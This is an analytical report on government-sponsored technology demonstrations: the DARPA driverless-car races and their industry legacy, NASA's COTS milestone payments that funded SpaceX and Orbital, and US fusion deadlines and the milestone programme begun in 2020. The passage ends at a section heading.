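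DARPA closed the area around the course in July and revealed the exact route two hours before the start. Teams therefore could not rehearse the course, and the race tested how well their vehicles coped with unfamiliar ground. The route had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees, as well as tunnels, soft sand and utility poles close to the road. It ended at Beer Bottle Pass, a steep, narrow descent beside a sheer drop.

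Stanford's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, finished in 6 hours and 53 minutes, at an average of 19.1 miles per hour. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles and one from Gray Team, of Metairie, Louisiana, also finished within the time limit. TerraMax, a large truck entered by the Oshkosh Truck Corporation, spent the night stopped in the desert with its engine running and finished the next day. By DARPA's count, all but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004. The course had changed, so the results are not strictly comparable. But vehicles from three separate organisations completed the 132 miles in time, so luck or an easier route is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

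Neither desert race involved traffic. Officials had paused a Carnegie Mellon vehicle when Stanley overtook it in 2005, so Stanley only had to drive around a stationary object. In the 2007 race, which DARPA called the Urban Challenge, the finalists shared the streets with each other and about 30 human-driven cars. Vehicles had to stay in lane, take their turn at junctions, cross car parks and choose their own way around blocked roads. DARPA scored them on speed and on how well they followed California's driving rules.

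Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, nearly failed to start because a giant video screen was interfering with its satellite positioning. Anthony Tether, DARPA's director, told New Equipment Digest (2017) that he had the screen turned off. Boss later got out of a traffic jam with a three-point turn and won the $2 million first prize. Stanford's Junior came second and Virginia Tech's Odin third, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007).

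### How the vehicles improved

After the 2005 race, DARPA concluded that every vehicle had been mechanically capable of finishing and that the race had largely been a contest of software. Thrun's *Toward Robotic Cars* describes the software in Stanford's car, Stanley. Five laser scanners on the car's roof measured distance from reflected light, a method called lidar. As the car moved, the software combined the readings into a three-dimensional set of points and searched it for vertical obstacles. Because the car could misjudge its own position, the software calculated the probability that an obstacle was there and marked the spot as blocked only if that probability exceeded a threshold.

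The lasers could detect obstacles only about 26 metres ahead, and this limited the car's speed. Stanley sometimes drove at almost 40 miles per hour, or about 17.9 metres per second, and took about 0.3 seconds to react. Suppose that it could slow by 5 metres per second every second on loose ground:

Distance covered before reacting: 17.9 × 0.3 ≈ 5.4 metres

Braking distance: 17.9² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 32 metres

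The car would need about 37 metres to stop, 11 more than its lasers could cover. On these assumptions, it could not safely exceed about 33 miles per hour using lasers alone.

Stanford used the lasers on its car, Stanley, to train the software for a camera. The camera could see much farther than the lasers, but its software had no preset description of safe ground. The lasers identified a clear patch just in front of the car, and the software learned that patch's colour and texture and searched the rest of the picture for similar ground. It repeated this ten times a second, so it could adapt when the surface changed from gravel to a dry lake bed. The technique extended the detection range by up to 200 metres. Stanley also learned to recognise rough ground and slow down for it.

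The position given by satellite and motion sensors could also be off by a metre or more. The Stanford team calculated that at many points on the course, driving 66 centimetres farther left would have been fatal. Stanley therefore used its lasers to find the edges of the road and correct its course. Other successful teams added information from aerial photographs to DARPA's rough map. Urmson says that combining such data with live sensor readings was novel at the time.

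Junior had to drive in traffic, so its sensors covered every direction, not just the road ahead as Stanley's had. The main new device was a spinning Velodyne unit with 64 lasers that took more than a million distance measurements a second. Junior looked for moving cars by comparing each scan with the next. If a spot was empty in the first and occupied in the second, something might have moved there. The software then kept many competing estimates of where each car was and discarded those that fitted new readings badly.

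Junior also had to make decisions that Stanley did not. It calculated the expected driving time to its destination from every point on the map, then weighed that against surrounding traffic before changing lanes or turning. If other vehicles blocked the way, it waited for a set period and then gradually relaxed its normal driving rules. At a blocked road, it could plan a five-point turn in less than a second.

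Many of the underlying methods were older than the races. Carnegie Mellon, for example, had used machine learning to steer cars in the 1990s. Making all the parts work together in one vehicle was harder. The National Research Council had predicted in 2002 that this would probably be the greatest technical obstacle, and DARPA's prizes rewarded only complete vehicles. But Thrun wrote that both contests were far simpler than everyday driving and that the vehicles were still far too unreliable for practical use.

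### Who paid for the races

DARPA spent about $7.8 million on site visits, route surveys, tracking equipment and contractors to run the 2005 race, plus the $2 million prize. Later DARPA spending records list a budget of about $21.0 million for the desert races, called the Grand Challenge, and $25.2 million for the 2007 race, called the Urban Challenge. New Equipment Digest gives a total of about $30 million for the 2007 race.

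These sums leave out much of what the teams spent. The 43 semi-finalist teams in 2005 had more than 1,000 members, many of whom gave much of their own time, and only one team won any prize money. By 2007, according to Make's *Cars Without Drivers* (2008), some teams had millions of dollars in backing and others were five or six enthusiasts who had modified their own cars. One entry from Kokomo, Indiana, carried advertisements for an Italian restaurant and a fabrication shop. Make found that better-funded teams generally did better, though the cheap vehicles also performed respectably.

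For the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA funded some teams directly as well as offering prizes. In September 2006 it signed contracts worth up to $1 million each with 11 universities and companies, which totaled about $10.2 million after later adjustments. All three prize-winning universities held one of these contracts, so the results are weak evidence of what a prize can achieve without ordinary research funding.

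### From the teams to the companies

Google co-founder Larry Page flew in to watch the 2007 race. Page already knew Thrun, and in 2009 asked him to assemble a team to build a driverless car. Thrun told New Equipment Digest that his first hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge: Mike Montemerlo, Chris Urmson, Anthony Levandowski, Dirk Haehnel and Dmitri Dolgov. In 2016 the project became a separate company, Waymo, and a year later at least eight of its employees were veterans of the races.

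Urmson writes that Google's cars also built on many themes from the DARPA contests, including detailed maps, a mix of lasers, cameras and radar, and machine learning to predict what other road users would do. Google's interest predated the 2007 result. The company was among the sponsors of Stanford's racing team, and Make reported seeing its name on one of that year's entries.

Other race veterans founded companies of their own, some after working at Google. Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019) traced several of these connections.

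| Company | Connection with the races |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Chris Urmson helped to lead Carnegie Mellon's teams |
| Argo AI | Bryan Salesky led software for Carnegie Mellon in 2007 |
| Torc Robotics | The company entered the 2007 race with Virginia Tech |
| Cruise | Kyle Vogt helped to build a vehicle at MIT for the 2004 race |
| Nuro | Dave Ferguson led planning software for Carnegie Mellon in 2007 |
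| Zoox | Jesse Levinson wrote algorithms for Stanford's 2007 car |
| May Mobility | Edwin Olson was on MIT's 2007 team |
| Optimus Ride | Sertac Karaman and Albert Huang were on MIT's 2007 team |

Several of these companies did not last. Argo AI, in which Ford had promised to invest up to $1 billion, closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen withdrew their support. Optimus Ride stopped operating as an independent business earlier that year, when the car-parts maker Magna took on its staff and technology. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Success in a race could help an engineer raise money, but it did not show that the resulting company could survive long enough to turn a demonstration into a viable commercial product.

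A list of founders can also make the races look more important than they were, because it includes only companies connected to them. By late 2017 more than 40 companies, including Apple, BMW and Samsung, had permits to test autonomous vehicles in California. To measure how much of the industry came from the races, a researcher would need to examine the staff of all these firms, including those that hired nobody from the teams.

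### Driverless services since the races

By mid-2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, according to Buntz. By then its cars had covered 96 million miles with no human driver. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided 1.4 million rides in the first quarter of 2025, or about 108,000 a week. Tesla began a small pilot service in Austin that June.

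Waymo reported that its cars had 79% fewer crashes serious enough to set off an airbag than human drivers would have had. The comparison uses the company's own data, and the result depends on whether the human benchmark matches the roads and conditions in which Waymo operates. The cars have also driven too few miles to show whether they prevent deaths. The US has a little over one road death for every 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have been involved in only about one over the distance Waymo covered.

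Even so, 96 million miles is far more evidence than a race can provide. If all 11 finalists had completed the 2007 course, they would have driven about 660 miles in total. Urmson told New Equipment Digest that building a vehicle that works all the time is much harder than building one that mostly works. Private companies paid for most of the work of making the vehicles reliable, which took far longer than the races.

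### How much the races caused

New Equipment Digest compared the 2007 race's budget of about $30 million with an estimate that the market for autonomous-vehicle technology had reached $100 billion ten years later. If the race had created that entire market, the return would be more than 3,000 to one. DARPA was more cautious in 2014, conceding that "it isn't easy to quantify the effects" of its contests. Tether, its former director, drew a more direct link, saying that once the race had shown what was possible, "the Google people came in with the money".

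The best evidence that the races affected the industry is that competitors went to work in it. All five of Google's first driverless-car hires had competed in 2007, and several went on to start or lead other companies. The races also attracted newcomers. Of the 195 teams that applied in 2005, 160 had not entered the year before, and university applicants began to mention the race as a reason for wanting to study engineering. The Council had said in 2002 that there were few robotics experts, so even a modest increase could have mattered to a company that wanted to hire a whole team.

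Velodyne's laser sensor is a second, more specific link between the races and the industry. David Hall, the company's founder, built a rotating set of 64 lasers for his vehicle in the 2005 race. The vehicle stopped after 26 miles, but DARPA singled out the sensor as a novel design. By 2007, Velodyne was selling a version for $75,000, and other teams were using the sensor. Companies then bought it, and it became standard equipment in the industry. Buntz credits the 2005 race with directly inspiring the sensor.

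The main argument against crediting the races is that the research was already well advanced. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns had been developing computer vision for cars since the 1980s. Carnegie Mellon's camera-based steering, combined with an early radar system, had driven cars for thousands of miles by 1997. Many of the people Google hired might have become experts in driverless vehicles without the races, and Google could have found them in the same university laboratories.

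However, Urmson recalls that most American research on automated road driving faded after the 1997 highway demonstration, as funding moved to military projects and carmakers concentrated on driver aids. He says the announcement of the DARPA races revived the field. Urmson owed much of his career to the races, so his account is not neutral, but the lull makes it harder to argue that laboratory progress would have produced the same companies at the same time without them.

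Cheaper equipment explains some of the later growth but not Google's decision to start its driverless-car project. The price of a laser sensor fell from $75,000 to a few hundred dollars over about two decades, mostly after the project began in 2009. Faster chips and better machine learning also arrived largely after that. These changes would have helped any company building driverless cars, even if DARPA had never held a race. They are a strong reason not to credit the races with the number of rides Waymo sells today.

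The effect of Google's money is hard to separate from the effect of the races. General Motors was the main corporate sponsor of the team that won in 2007, so it knew at least as much as Google about what the cars could do. But carmakers cut their research during the recession that followed, and General Motors filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009. Larry Burns, the company's head of research at the time of the race, said that car-industry executives expected the technology to mature between 2030 and 2040. In his view, Google's founders brought the industry forward by at least a decade.

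Burns was a paid consultant to Waymo when he said this, and he was crediting Google rather than DARPA. Still, the same demonstration led to a large new project at a firm with plenty of spare money and, at first, to very little at a firm without it. The race may have helped Page decide the idea was worth funding and shown him whom to hire, but it could not have supplied the years of investment that followed.

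Independent records show that both people and a sensor design moved from the teams into companies, which is moderate evidence that the races made the American industry start sooner. The evidence about how much sooner is weak, because no similar field without a race offers a fair comparison and Google became involved while the races were still going on. There is no evidence that driverless taxis would never have arrived without DARPA.

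### The military goal and a race without a winner

The armed forces gained much less than private industry. Oshkosh adapted its racing technology to an unmanned military cargo truck, which it demonstrated to the Army in January 2006. It later developed an unmanned TerraMax for the Marine Corps, and Torc worked on smaller Marine vehicles. The Army still fell far short of the one-third target, though it found ground robots useful for jobs such as disabling roadside bombs, according to Defense Daily.

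The goal had also lost its original meaning by then. Congress had defined "operational ground combat vehicles" as those the Army bought through Future Combat Systems, and the Pentagon cancelled that programme in 2009, before it produced the planned fleet. The races had demonstrated a vehicle that could carry supplies across a desert, but they did not test whether a robot could survive in combat, and they could not make the Army buy one.

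DARPA's later contests did not reliably repeat the success of 2005. In 2018 it announced the Launch Challenge, which asked companies to send small satellites into orbit twice within a few weeks, from sites they would learn only shortly beforehand. DARPA budgeted about $18.6 million for the contest and paid $1.2 million to three companies that qualified. Vector ran out of money, and Virgin Orbit withdrew to concentrate on its own rocket. Astra, the only company left, called off its final launch attempt in March 2020 less than a minute before the planned liftoff.

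DARPA closed the contest without awarding the main prize. It had offered double the prize money for a second race after the 2004 race failed, but it did not repeat this contest. Astra continued with other funding and reached orbit in November 2021.

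## NASA's payments for demonstrated cargo flights

Between 2006 and 2013, NASA paid three companies in instalments to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. It released each instalment only after the company had met an agreed milestone. NASA could not expect companies to build orbital rockets if it paid only the winner, as DARPA had in its desert races. SpaceX and Orbital Sciences reached the station. NASA dropped Rocketplane Kistler after 14 months because the company could not raise enough private money.

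NASA called the programme Commercial Orbital Transportation Services, or COTS. It was a public demonstration programme run by an agency, not a demonstration mandate, because no law required it. Congress had told NASA in 1998 to buy space transport from American companies in most cases, and in 2005 to plan for commercial support of its missions, but neither act required a demonstration or set a date. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, decided to set aside $500 million for COTS over five years.

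### An investment instead of a purchase

After the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, President George W. Bush decided to retire the shuttles by 2010 and send astronauts back to the Moon. The space station would still need food, water and spare parts. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's own history of the Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme, reports that many NASA engineers saw COTS as a "side bet". NASA was building its own new rocket, and Russian, European and Japanese craft could also carry cargo.

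Griffin had run In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund, and wanted NASA to act more like an investor. Under NASA's usual cost-plus contracts, the government reimburses a company's costs, including overruns, and adds a fee. Griffin compared the fixed milestone payments to paying a house builder when the foundation is finished, then the frame, then the roof.

The 1958 act that founded NASA allows it to enter into "other transactions" as well as contracts. NASA used this power to sign Space Act agreements, which are exempt from most standard federal rules on contracts and grants. The companies kept most rights to their inventions, and NASA could not cancel an agreement merely because it had changed its mind.

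NASA could not use the demonstration agreements to buy goods or services for itself. Two losing companies challenged the arrangement before the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. In 2008 the office accepted that the programme's main purpose was to stimulate a commercial market. NASA would have to hold a separate competition and sign ordinary contracts to buy cargo deliveries.

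NASA set few technical requirements. A company offering to carry cargo in a pressurised cabin had to show that it could deliver 8,400 kilograms a year to low orbit, but it could choose the size of its spacecraft, the number of flights and the launch site. Twenty companies submitted 21 proposals by March 2006. The judges disregarded past performance on government contracts, which would have favoured established firms. They also took advice from a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, who told NASA's engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered more than its technical ability.

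None of the six finalists was a major aerospace contractor. SpaceX, which the internet entrepreneur Elon Musk had founded in 2002, was the clear first choice. NASA's advisers split evenly over the second choice. Rocketplane Kistler had an advanced rocket design but weak finances, while SpaceDev had a better business plan but a riskier design. NASA chose Rocketplane Kistler, and in August 2006 it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million.

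### SpaceX's milestones

SpaceX's original agreement had 22 milestones, averaging about $12.6 million each. NASA later added 18 more, worth $118 million in total, or about $6.6 million each. The milestones covered SpaceX's progress from design documents to a working delivery.

| Stage | What SpaceX had to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews | Present its requirements, preliminary design and detailed design to NASA engineers | Reviews began in late 2006 |
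| Financing | Prove in three rounds that it could pay its share of the cost | Complete by March 2009 |
| Tests on the ground and in the air | Fire engines, practise loading cargo and test the parachutes | A helicopter dropped a test capsule from 14,000 feet in August 2010 |
| First demonstration flight | Put its Dragon capsule into orbit, manoeuvre it and recover it | Success on 8 December 2010 |
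| Second demonstration flight | Fly close to the space station | SpaceX combined this with the third flight |
| Third demonstration flight | Attach Dragon to the station and deliver cargo | Success on 25 May 2012 |

For a major review, NASA specialists read SpaceX's documents and submitted as many as 600 comments, which programme staff filtered before passing them on. SpaceX could reject the advice unless it concerned safety. NASA could pay within three days of approving a milestone.

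As Dragon approached the station on the final demonstration flight, a reflection from the Japanese laboratory module caused its laser sensor and thermal cameras to give conflicting readings. SpaceX ordered the capsule to retreat, narrowed the laser's field of view with a software change and tried again. An astronaut then caught Dragon with the station's robotic arm. The capsule delivered 1,014 pounds of cargo and splashed down in the Pacific six days later. Dragon had performed the job NASA wanted to buy, unlike the 1997 automated-highway demonstration, which used staged traffic on an empty road.

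SpaceX had planned to finish by September 2009, more than two and a half years earlier than it did. The agreement set no penalty for lateness, and NASA let the company continue as long as it was making technical progress. Alan Lindenmoyer, the programme's manager, said new rockets typically arrive at least 27 months later than first projected.

NASA also later added to the fixed prices it had agreed to pay. By 2010 the shuttle was about to retire and President Obama had cancelled NASA's replacement rocket, so NASA had come to depend on its commercial cargo program, previously a secondary effort. Congress approved another $300 million. SpaceX and Orbital each received $118 million for extra milestones, which raised SpaceX's total by 42% and Orbital's by 69%. The money paid for new tests and improvements, not for overruns on the old milestones. But according to Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president,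 several of these tests had been in the company's original proposal and were cut because NASA could not afford them, so the original price covered a less thoroughly tested system.

SpaceX spent about $454 million of its own on the work, against $396 million from NASA.

### The company that could not raise its share

Rocketplane Kistler's reusable K-1 rocket looked closer to completion than its rivals. By 2004 its original developer, Kistler Aerospace, had built about 75% of the hardware but had gone bankrupt with debts of more than $600 million. NASA offered Kistler a contract without competition that year, then withdrew it after SpaceX protested. A space-tourism company later bought Kistler about six weeks before COTS proposals were due.

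The new company met its first two technical milestones on time. It was a month late in raising its first $40 million, and its investment bank then advised it to raise the rest in one round. NASA agreed to combine two later financing milestones into a single target of $500 million by May 2007. By July the company had raised only $300 million, and in October NASA ended the agreement. Because NASA had set early financing milestones to limit its losses, it had paid out only $32.1 million, less than a sixth of what it had promised.

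Randy Brinkley, the company's president, blamed NASA for refusing to promise to buy cargo flights. In April 2007 NASA had extended its transport contract with Russia for $719 million, and that summer it suggested that it might buy only three commercial flights. The American mortgage crisis was also starting to frighten investors. Brinkley had an obvious motive for blaming NASA, but Lindenmoyer drew much the same lesson despite having good reason to defend the agency. In a 2010 paper that Hackler reprints, he advised NASA not to expect companies to raise money from financial markets unless the agency was willing to commit to buying their services. Most of the companies that needed outside investment had raised the same concern.

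In February 2008 NASA gave the remaining $170 million to Orbital Sciences, an established maker of small rockets and satellites that could pay its share from its own funds. Orbital planned to reach the station in December 2010 but arrived in September 2013. Its launch pad in Virginia took two years longer than planned and cost about three times the estimate. Its engines, which a Soviet factory had built decades earlier for a Moon rocket, had corroded in storage and needed repairs. Orbital spent about $590 million. The government spent $425 million, which included NASA's $288 million in milestone payments and public money for the launch site.

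### How much cheaper was Falcon 9?

NASA also estimated what Falcon 9, the rocket SpaceX developed to launch Dragon, would have cost under a traditional programme. It used a standard cost model, which predicts costs from technical details such as weight and from assumptions about how the project is managed. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives two sets of results, in 2010 dollars.

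| | Traditional approach | More commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First estimates | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Estimates after a visit to SpaceX | $1,383 million | $443 million |

SpaceX spent far less than first estimated. In *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, Musk put the cost of developing Falcon 9 at just over $300 million and Dragon at about $300 million more. Hackler says developing and demonstrating the rocket cost about $400 million, possibly as little as a tenth of the projected amount.

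The tenfold saving depends on an estimate that NASA had already replaced. When its analysts visited SpaceX, they learned that Falcon 9 used more off-the-shelf parts, and more parts from the smaller Falcon 1, than they had assumed. They also found mistakes in their inputs, such as structural weight entered as electronics. The corrected estimate for a traditional programme was about a third of the original, even though it included two test rockets instead of one.

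The two revised figures do not cover the same items either. The traditional estimate includes $104 million for the contractor's fee, $94 million for programme support and $285 million for contingencies, and the commercial estimate leaves all three out. Without them, the traditional estimate would be:

1,383 − 104 − 94 − 285 = $900 million

That is about twice the commercial estimate of $443 million, not three times.

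Even the twofold difference partly reflects the analysts' assumptions. They assumed that the commercial version would have stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management, fixed funding and no government oversight, and that the traditional version would have roughly the reverse. The results estimate how much money these conditions would save but cannot show that milestone payments create them. The commercial estimate was close to SpaceX's reported spending partly because the analysts had adjusted it after seeing how SpaceX worked.

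NASA did not analyse in detail why SpaceX's costs were so low. SpaceX credited its small workforce, limited infrastructure and in-house manufacturing. It made parts itself because it estimated that each dollar of subcontracted work really cost $3 to $5. NASA had already praised this in-house manufacturing when it chose the company in 2006. The low costs may therefore owe more to SpaceX than to NASA's programme, although a cost-plus contract with close oversight might well have raised them.

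### The cargo contracts

In December 2008 NASA awarded the contracts that Rocketplane Kistler's investors had wanted to see. SpaceX won $1.6 billion for 12 cargo flights and Orbital won $1.9 billion for eight. SpaceX's contract was worth about four times the total milestone payments it ever received. NASA committed to buying the service well before either company had demonstrated it, and before either had launched the rocket it planned to use. Falcon 9 first flew in June 2010.

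A sceptic could argue that private development depended more on this guaranteed customer than on the demonstrations. Griffin had intended from the start that successful companies would take over the station's cargo market, and investors refused to back Rocketplane Kistler without firmer evidence that this would happen. Orbital ran its programme at a loss in the hope of earning the money back from later flights. It had originally agreed to demonstrate an unpressurised cargo module, but its 2008 contract covered only pressurised cargo, so it asked NASA to change the demonstration to match.

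The sceptical argument is strong, but the contract was less important than its size suggests. The $1.6 billion had to cover building and flying 12 missions, whereas the milestone payments helped SpaceX develop a rocket and capsule when it had little to sell. In 2006 the company had fewer than 100 employees. Its first three Falcon 1 launches failed, and it did not reach orbit until September 2008, three months before it won the cargo contract. Shotwell recalled struggling in this period to keep the company in business and pay its staff.

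SpaceX had planned to follow Falcon 1 with a five-engine rocket, Falcon 5, but NASA's cargo needs led it to go straight to the nine-engine Falcon 9. The programme also provided technical help that a promise to buy cargo flights would not by itself have supplied. More than 100 NASA specialists advised the two companies. NASA's Ames Research Center helped SpaceX develop Dragon's heat shield from a material Ames had invented, and two space shuttles carried Dragon's laser sensor into orbit for testing.

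PlanetSpace, which had received NASA's advice but no milestone money, competed for the cargo contracts and lost to the two funded companies. This suggests the payments helped, but NASA had already judged PlanetSpace's business plan to be weaker, so the comparison is not a fair test.

The milestone payments probably did more than the cargo contract to get Falcon 9 and Dragon built, but the contract probably mattered more to SpaceX's survival after 2008 and its later growth. Their effects are hard to separate because companies competed for the milestone payments partly in the hope of winning a cargo contract. Shotwell thought that without NASA the company would probably be "limping instead of running". That is more plausible than Musk's 2012 statement that "we could not have started SpaceX" without NASA, since he had started it four years before the agreement.

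### The launch market afterwards

According to Marc Timm, who oversaw the COTS programme from NASA headquarters, the US government was the only customer for American launches by 2011. SpaceX then sold Falcon 9 launches to satellite companies and the armed forces, and its European competitor Arianespace increased the capacity of its Ariane rocket to compete on cost. By July 2013 SpaceX had about 3,000 employees. In *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program*, Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian (2026) say COTS inspired the fusion programme they helped run, and repeat the common view that COTS made the commercial launch industry possible.

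Moderate evidence suggests that the programme gave the United States a competitive new rocket sooner than it would otherwise have had one. Signed agreements, payments and design changes link NASA's money and needs to Falcon 9. The evidence that the programme created a whole industry is weaker. SpaceX was already developing its Falcon rockets and a concept for Dragon when NASA announced the competition, and most of the testimony about NASA's importance comes from NASA and the companies it paid.

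Orbital also had milestone payments, along with a larger cargo contract and far more experience than SpaceX, but in 2014 it was still hoping to find other major customers for Antares, the rocket it had developed under the programme. A guaranteed customer kept both companies flying, but only SpaceX had a rocket cheap enough to win a large share of the wider market. SpaceX's outside customers were buying satellite launches, and NASA was still the only buyer of cargo deliveries to orbit, the service that both companies had demonstrated.

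## Fusion deadlines in the 1980 law and milestone payments since 2020

In 1980 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to have a fusion test facility running by 1990 and set a goal of operating a demonstration power plant around 2000. The department built neither. In 2020 Congress authorised a programme of milestone payments, modelled on NASA's, for companies developing fusion plants. By September 2026 the department had paid eight companies $36.5 million, and the same companies had raised about $5.3 billion from private investors. Private investment was already growing quickly before the department chose the companies, although the department calls its money a catalyst for that investment.

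### What fusion is and what Q measures

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. Today's nuclear plants instead split heavy nuclei. Most fusion designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine into helium and release a fast neutron. A power plant would use the heat from this reaction to drive a turbine.

Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 180 million degrees Fahrenheit. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. It must also be dense enough and hold together long enough to fuse. Some machines confine the plasma with magnets, most often in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Others use lasers or electrical discharges to crush a small capsule of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

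Engineers measure progress by the scientific energy gain, Q:

Q = energy released by fusion ÷ energy put in to heat the plasma

A Q of 1 is called scientific breakeven. A plant that only reached it would still use far more electricity than it produced. Suppose that a plant heats its plasma with 100 megawatts, that its heating equipment draws 200 megawatts of electricity to do so, and that its turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity. Leaving out the plant's other equipment, its net output would be:

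At Q = 1: (100 + 100) × 0.4 − 200 = −120 megawatts

At Q = 5: (500 + 100) × 0.4 − 200 = 40 megawatts

On these assumptions, the plant would need a Q of 4 just to power its own heating. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a government laser laboratory, produced the first fusion reaction to release more energy than went directly into starting it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Fusion Energy* (2025). As of Stanciuc's 2026 industry survey, *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*, no company had proved that it could generate fusion energy on a commercial scale.

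### Two dated goals and no money of their own

The U.S. Congress's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* covers only fusion that uses magnets. It required the Secretary of Energy to start designing a "fusion engineering device" and ensure that it was operating by 1990. The device had to achieve at least a burning plasma, one that its own fusion reactions keep hot, and engineers would use it to test components.

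The act was less strict about the power plant, whose operation at the turn of the century was a "national goal". The plant had to be large enough for engineers to base a commercial design on it, but its electricity did not have to be competitively priced. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, traces the timetable to a plan the department's predecessor published in 1976. He describes the act as calling for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort.

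Congress stated in the act that a shortage of money, not technical barriers, was limiting progress. It called for the budget to rise by 25% in each of the fiscal years 1982 and 1983 and to double within seven years. But Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and appropriates the money each year in others. The 1980 act authorised only what that year's general authorisation law allowed, and the department could sign contracts only to the extent that later appropriations covered them.

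Fusion funding fell below the levels planned under the 1980 act almost at once, according to GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983). The budget was to grow 25% a year from $394 million in 1981, to $493 million in 1982 and $616 million in 1983. The department received $451 million and $466 million, 8% and 24% less than planned. The planned budget for 1988 was $788 million, twice the 1981 level, but the 1987 budget was only about $340 million, according to Porro in *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, U.S. Told*.

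### Why the department built neither facility

By April 1983 the department had dropped both the engineering device and the power plant, citing its budget. It planned instead to choose a design some time after 1988 and build one reactor of intermediate performance. It would then reduce its role and let industry decide whether fusion was worth commercialising.

The fusion manager at the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, told GAO that firms were willing to take part. But he and others in the industry said that firms would not commit large sums until somebody had built a prototype that showed fusion was commercially feasible. The department planned to step back just before companies were prepared to invest heavily, which would have left a gap in funding.

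Budget cuts only partly explain what happened. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a history written for Congress's research service, shows that the Reagan administration at first protected fusion. In its first budget, the administration requested $460 million for fusion, up from $396 million, while cutting the request for renewable energy from $654 million to $242 million. Fusion funding began to fall steeply with the request for 1986, after the energy crisis that had helped to produce the act was over.

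The science was not ready either, since no machine had reached breakeven when Congress passed the act. The department expected its new $314 million tokamak at Princeton to reach it in 1986. Dean says that this tokamak and two others, in England and Japan, eventually came close. By the mid-1990s the Princeton and English machines had each produced more than 10 megawatts of fusion power, but only for a few seconds.

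Materials were another problem, because neutrons would bombard the walls of a working reactor. The department stopped building a facility in Richland, Washington, that would have tested materials under those conditions. Its director of energy research told GAO that the facility could have produced the necessary data in three to five years, whereas the department's existing equipment would take 500 to 2,000 years.

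Full funding might have produced an engineering device, perhaps a few years late, but there is little reason to think it would have produced a power plant by 2000. Rowberg found that 20 years was the most optimistic schedule Congress ever considered for fusion, and that estimates of 40 to 50 years were circulating in the early 1980s. Congress believed that money was the only real obstacle but never tested this by providing full funding.

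Dean's statement that the act's provisions "were never implemented" is true of the machines but not of two other requirements. The department completed a study of the engineers and scientists it would need, and the panel of experts that the act required published its review, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Report of the Technical Panel on Magnetic Fusion* (1986).

American plans then became more international and less urgent. In 1987 officials told Congress that the country could not afford to develop fusion alone. Congress cut the fusion budget from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996, told the Department of Energy to concentrate on the underlying science, and had the Princeton tokamak shut down in 1997. The closest successor to the engineering device that the 1980 act called for is ITER, an experimental reactor that 33 countries, including the United States, are building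 together. GAO reports that ITER should begin operating in 2034, 44 years after the act's deadline.

The 1980 act produced no demonstration, so it offers no evidence of how private firms would have responded to one. Its history shows that a legal deadline has little force when meeting it costs billions of dollars and any later Congress can decline to fund the work. The automated-highway demonstration that Congress required took place on time in 1997, partly because a four-day event on a borrowed road was enough to meet the requirement.

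### How the milestone programme works

Around 2018, a new trade group, the Fusion Industry Association, began asking Congress and the Department of Energy to copy NASA's milestone payments. By then, several fusion companies had started to raise more than $100 million each. Congress authorised a milestone programme in the Energy Act of 2020, and the department opened the competition for it in September 2022.

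The most detailed account of what followed is the 2026 retrospective by Hsu and colleagues, who helped to run the programme. Hsu led its design and now works for the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital. He and his co-author Wurzel have financial interests in some of the companies the paper discusses, and others are clients of the employer of a third co-author, Subramanian. All three have reasons to present the programme as worthwhile and to favour generous terms for companies, but they are unusually frank about its failures.

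The law required the department to use other transaction agreements, as NASA had for its cargo flights, and to pay companies only after they met a technical milestone. It described the programme's purpose as research that would enable full-scale fusion systems with significantly better performance within ten years, but it did not require anyone to build a power plant.

Each company proposes its own milestones, with measurable targets, and negotiates them with the department. Independent experts later review the company's technical report on each result, sometimes on site. The payment must be less than half of what the milestone cost, so private money covers the rest.

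The department waived the usual cost-share rules to do this. Those rules would have required each company to keep detailed federal accounts to prove what it had spent. Instead, the department accepted a short estimate of each milestone's total cost.

Each company also had to deliver a preconceptual design (an early, approximate design) for a fusion pilot plant and a technology roadmap listing the research still needed to build it, both within 18 months of signing. After five years, a company must have either produced a preliminary engineering design for the plant or significantly improved the performance of its type of fusion.

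A pilot plant is meant to show whether fusion could be a business. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, said in 2021 that such a plant should produce, for example, more than 50 megawatts of net electricity for over three hours. The plant in the earlier example would need a Q of at least 5.25 to do that. But a company can complete the programme without building a pilot plant. The department is paying for tested components, computer models and designs. Companies would demonstrate a complete plant later, mostly at private expense.

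The department had expected to choose three to five companies, but in May 2023 it chose eight, with five different approaches to fusion. Hsu and Wurzel had argued for all eight because any one approach might fail and because more companies would attract more private investment. But each company received less as a result, since the department had only $50 million for the first 18 months.

### A year of negotiation

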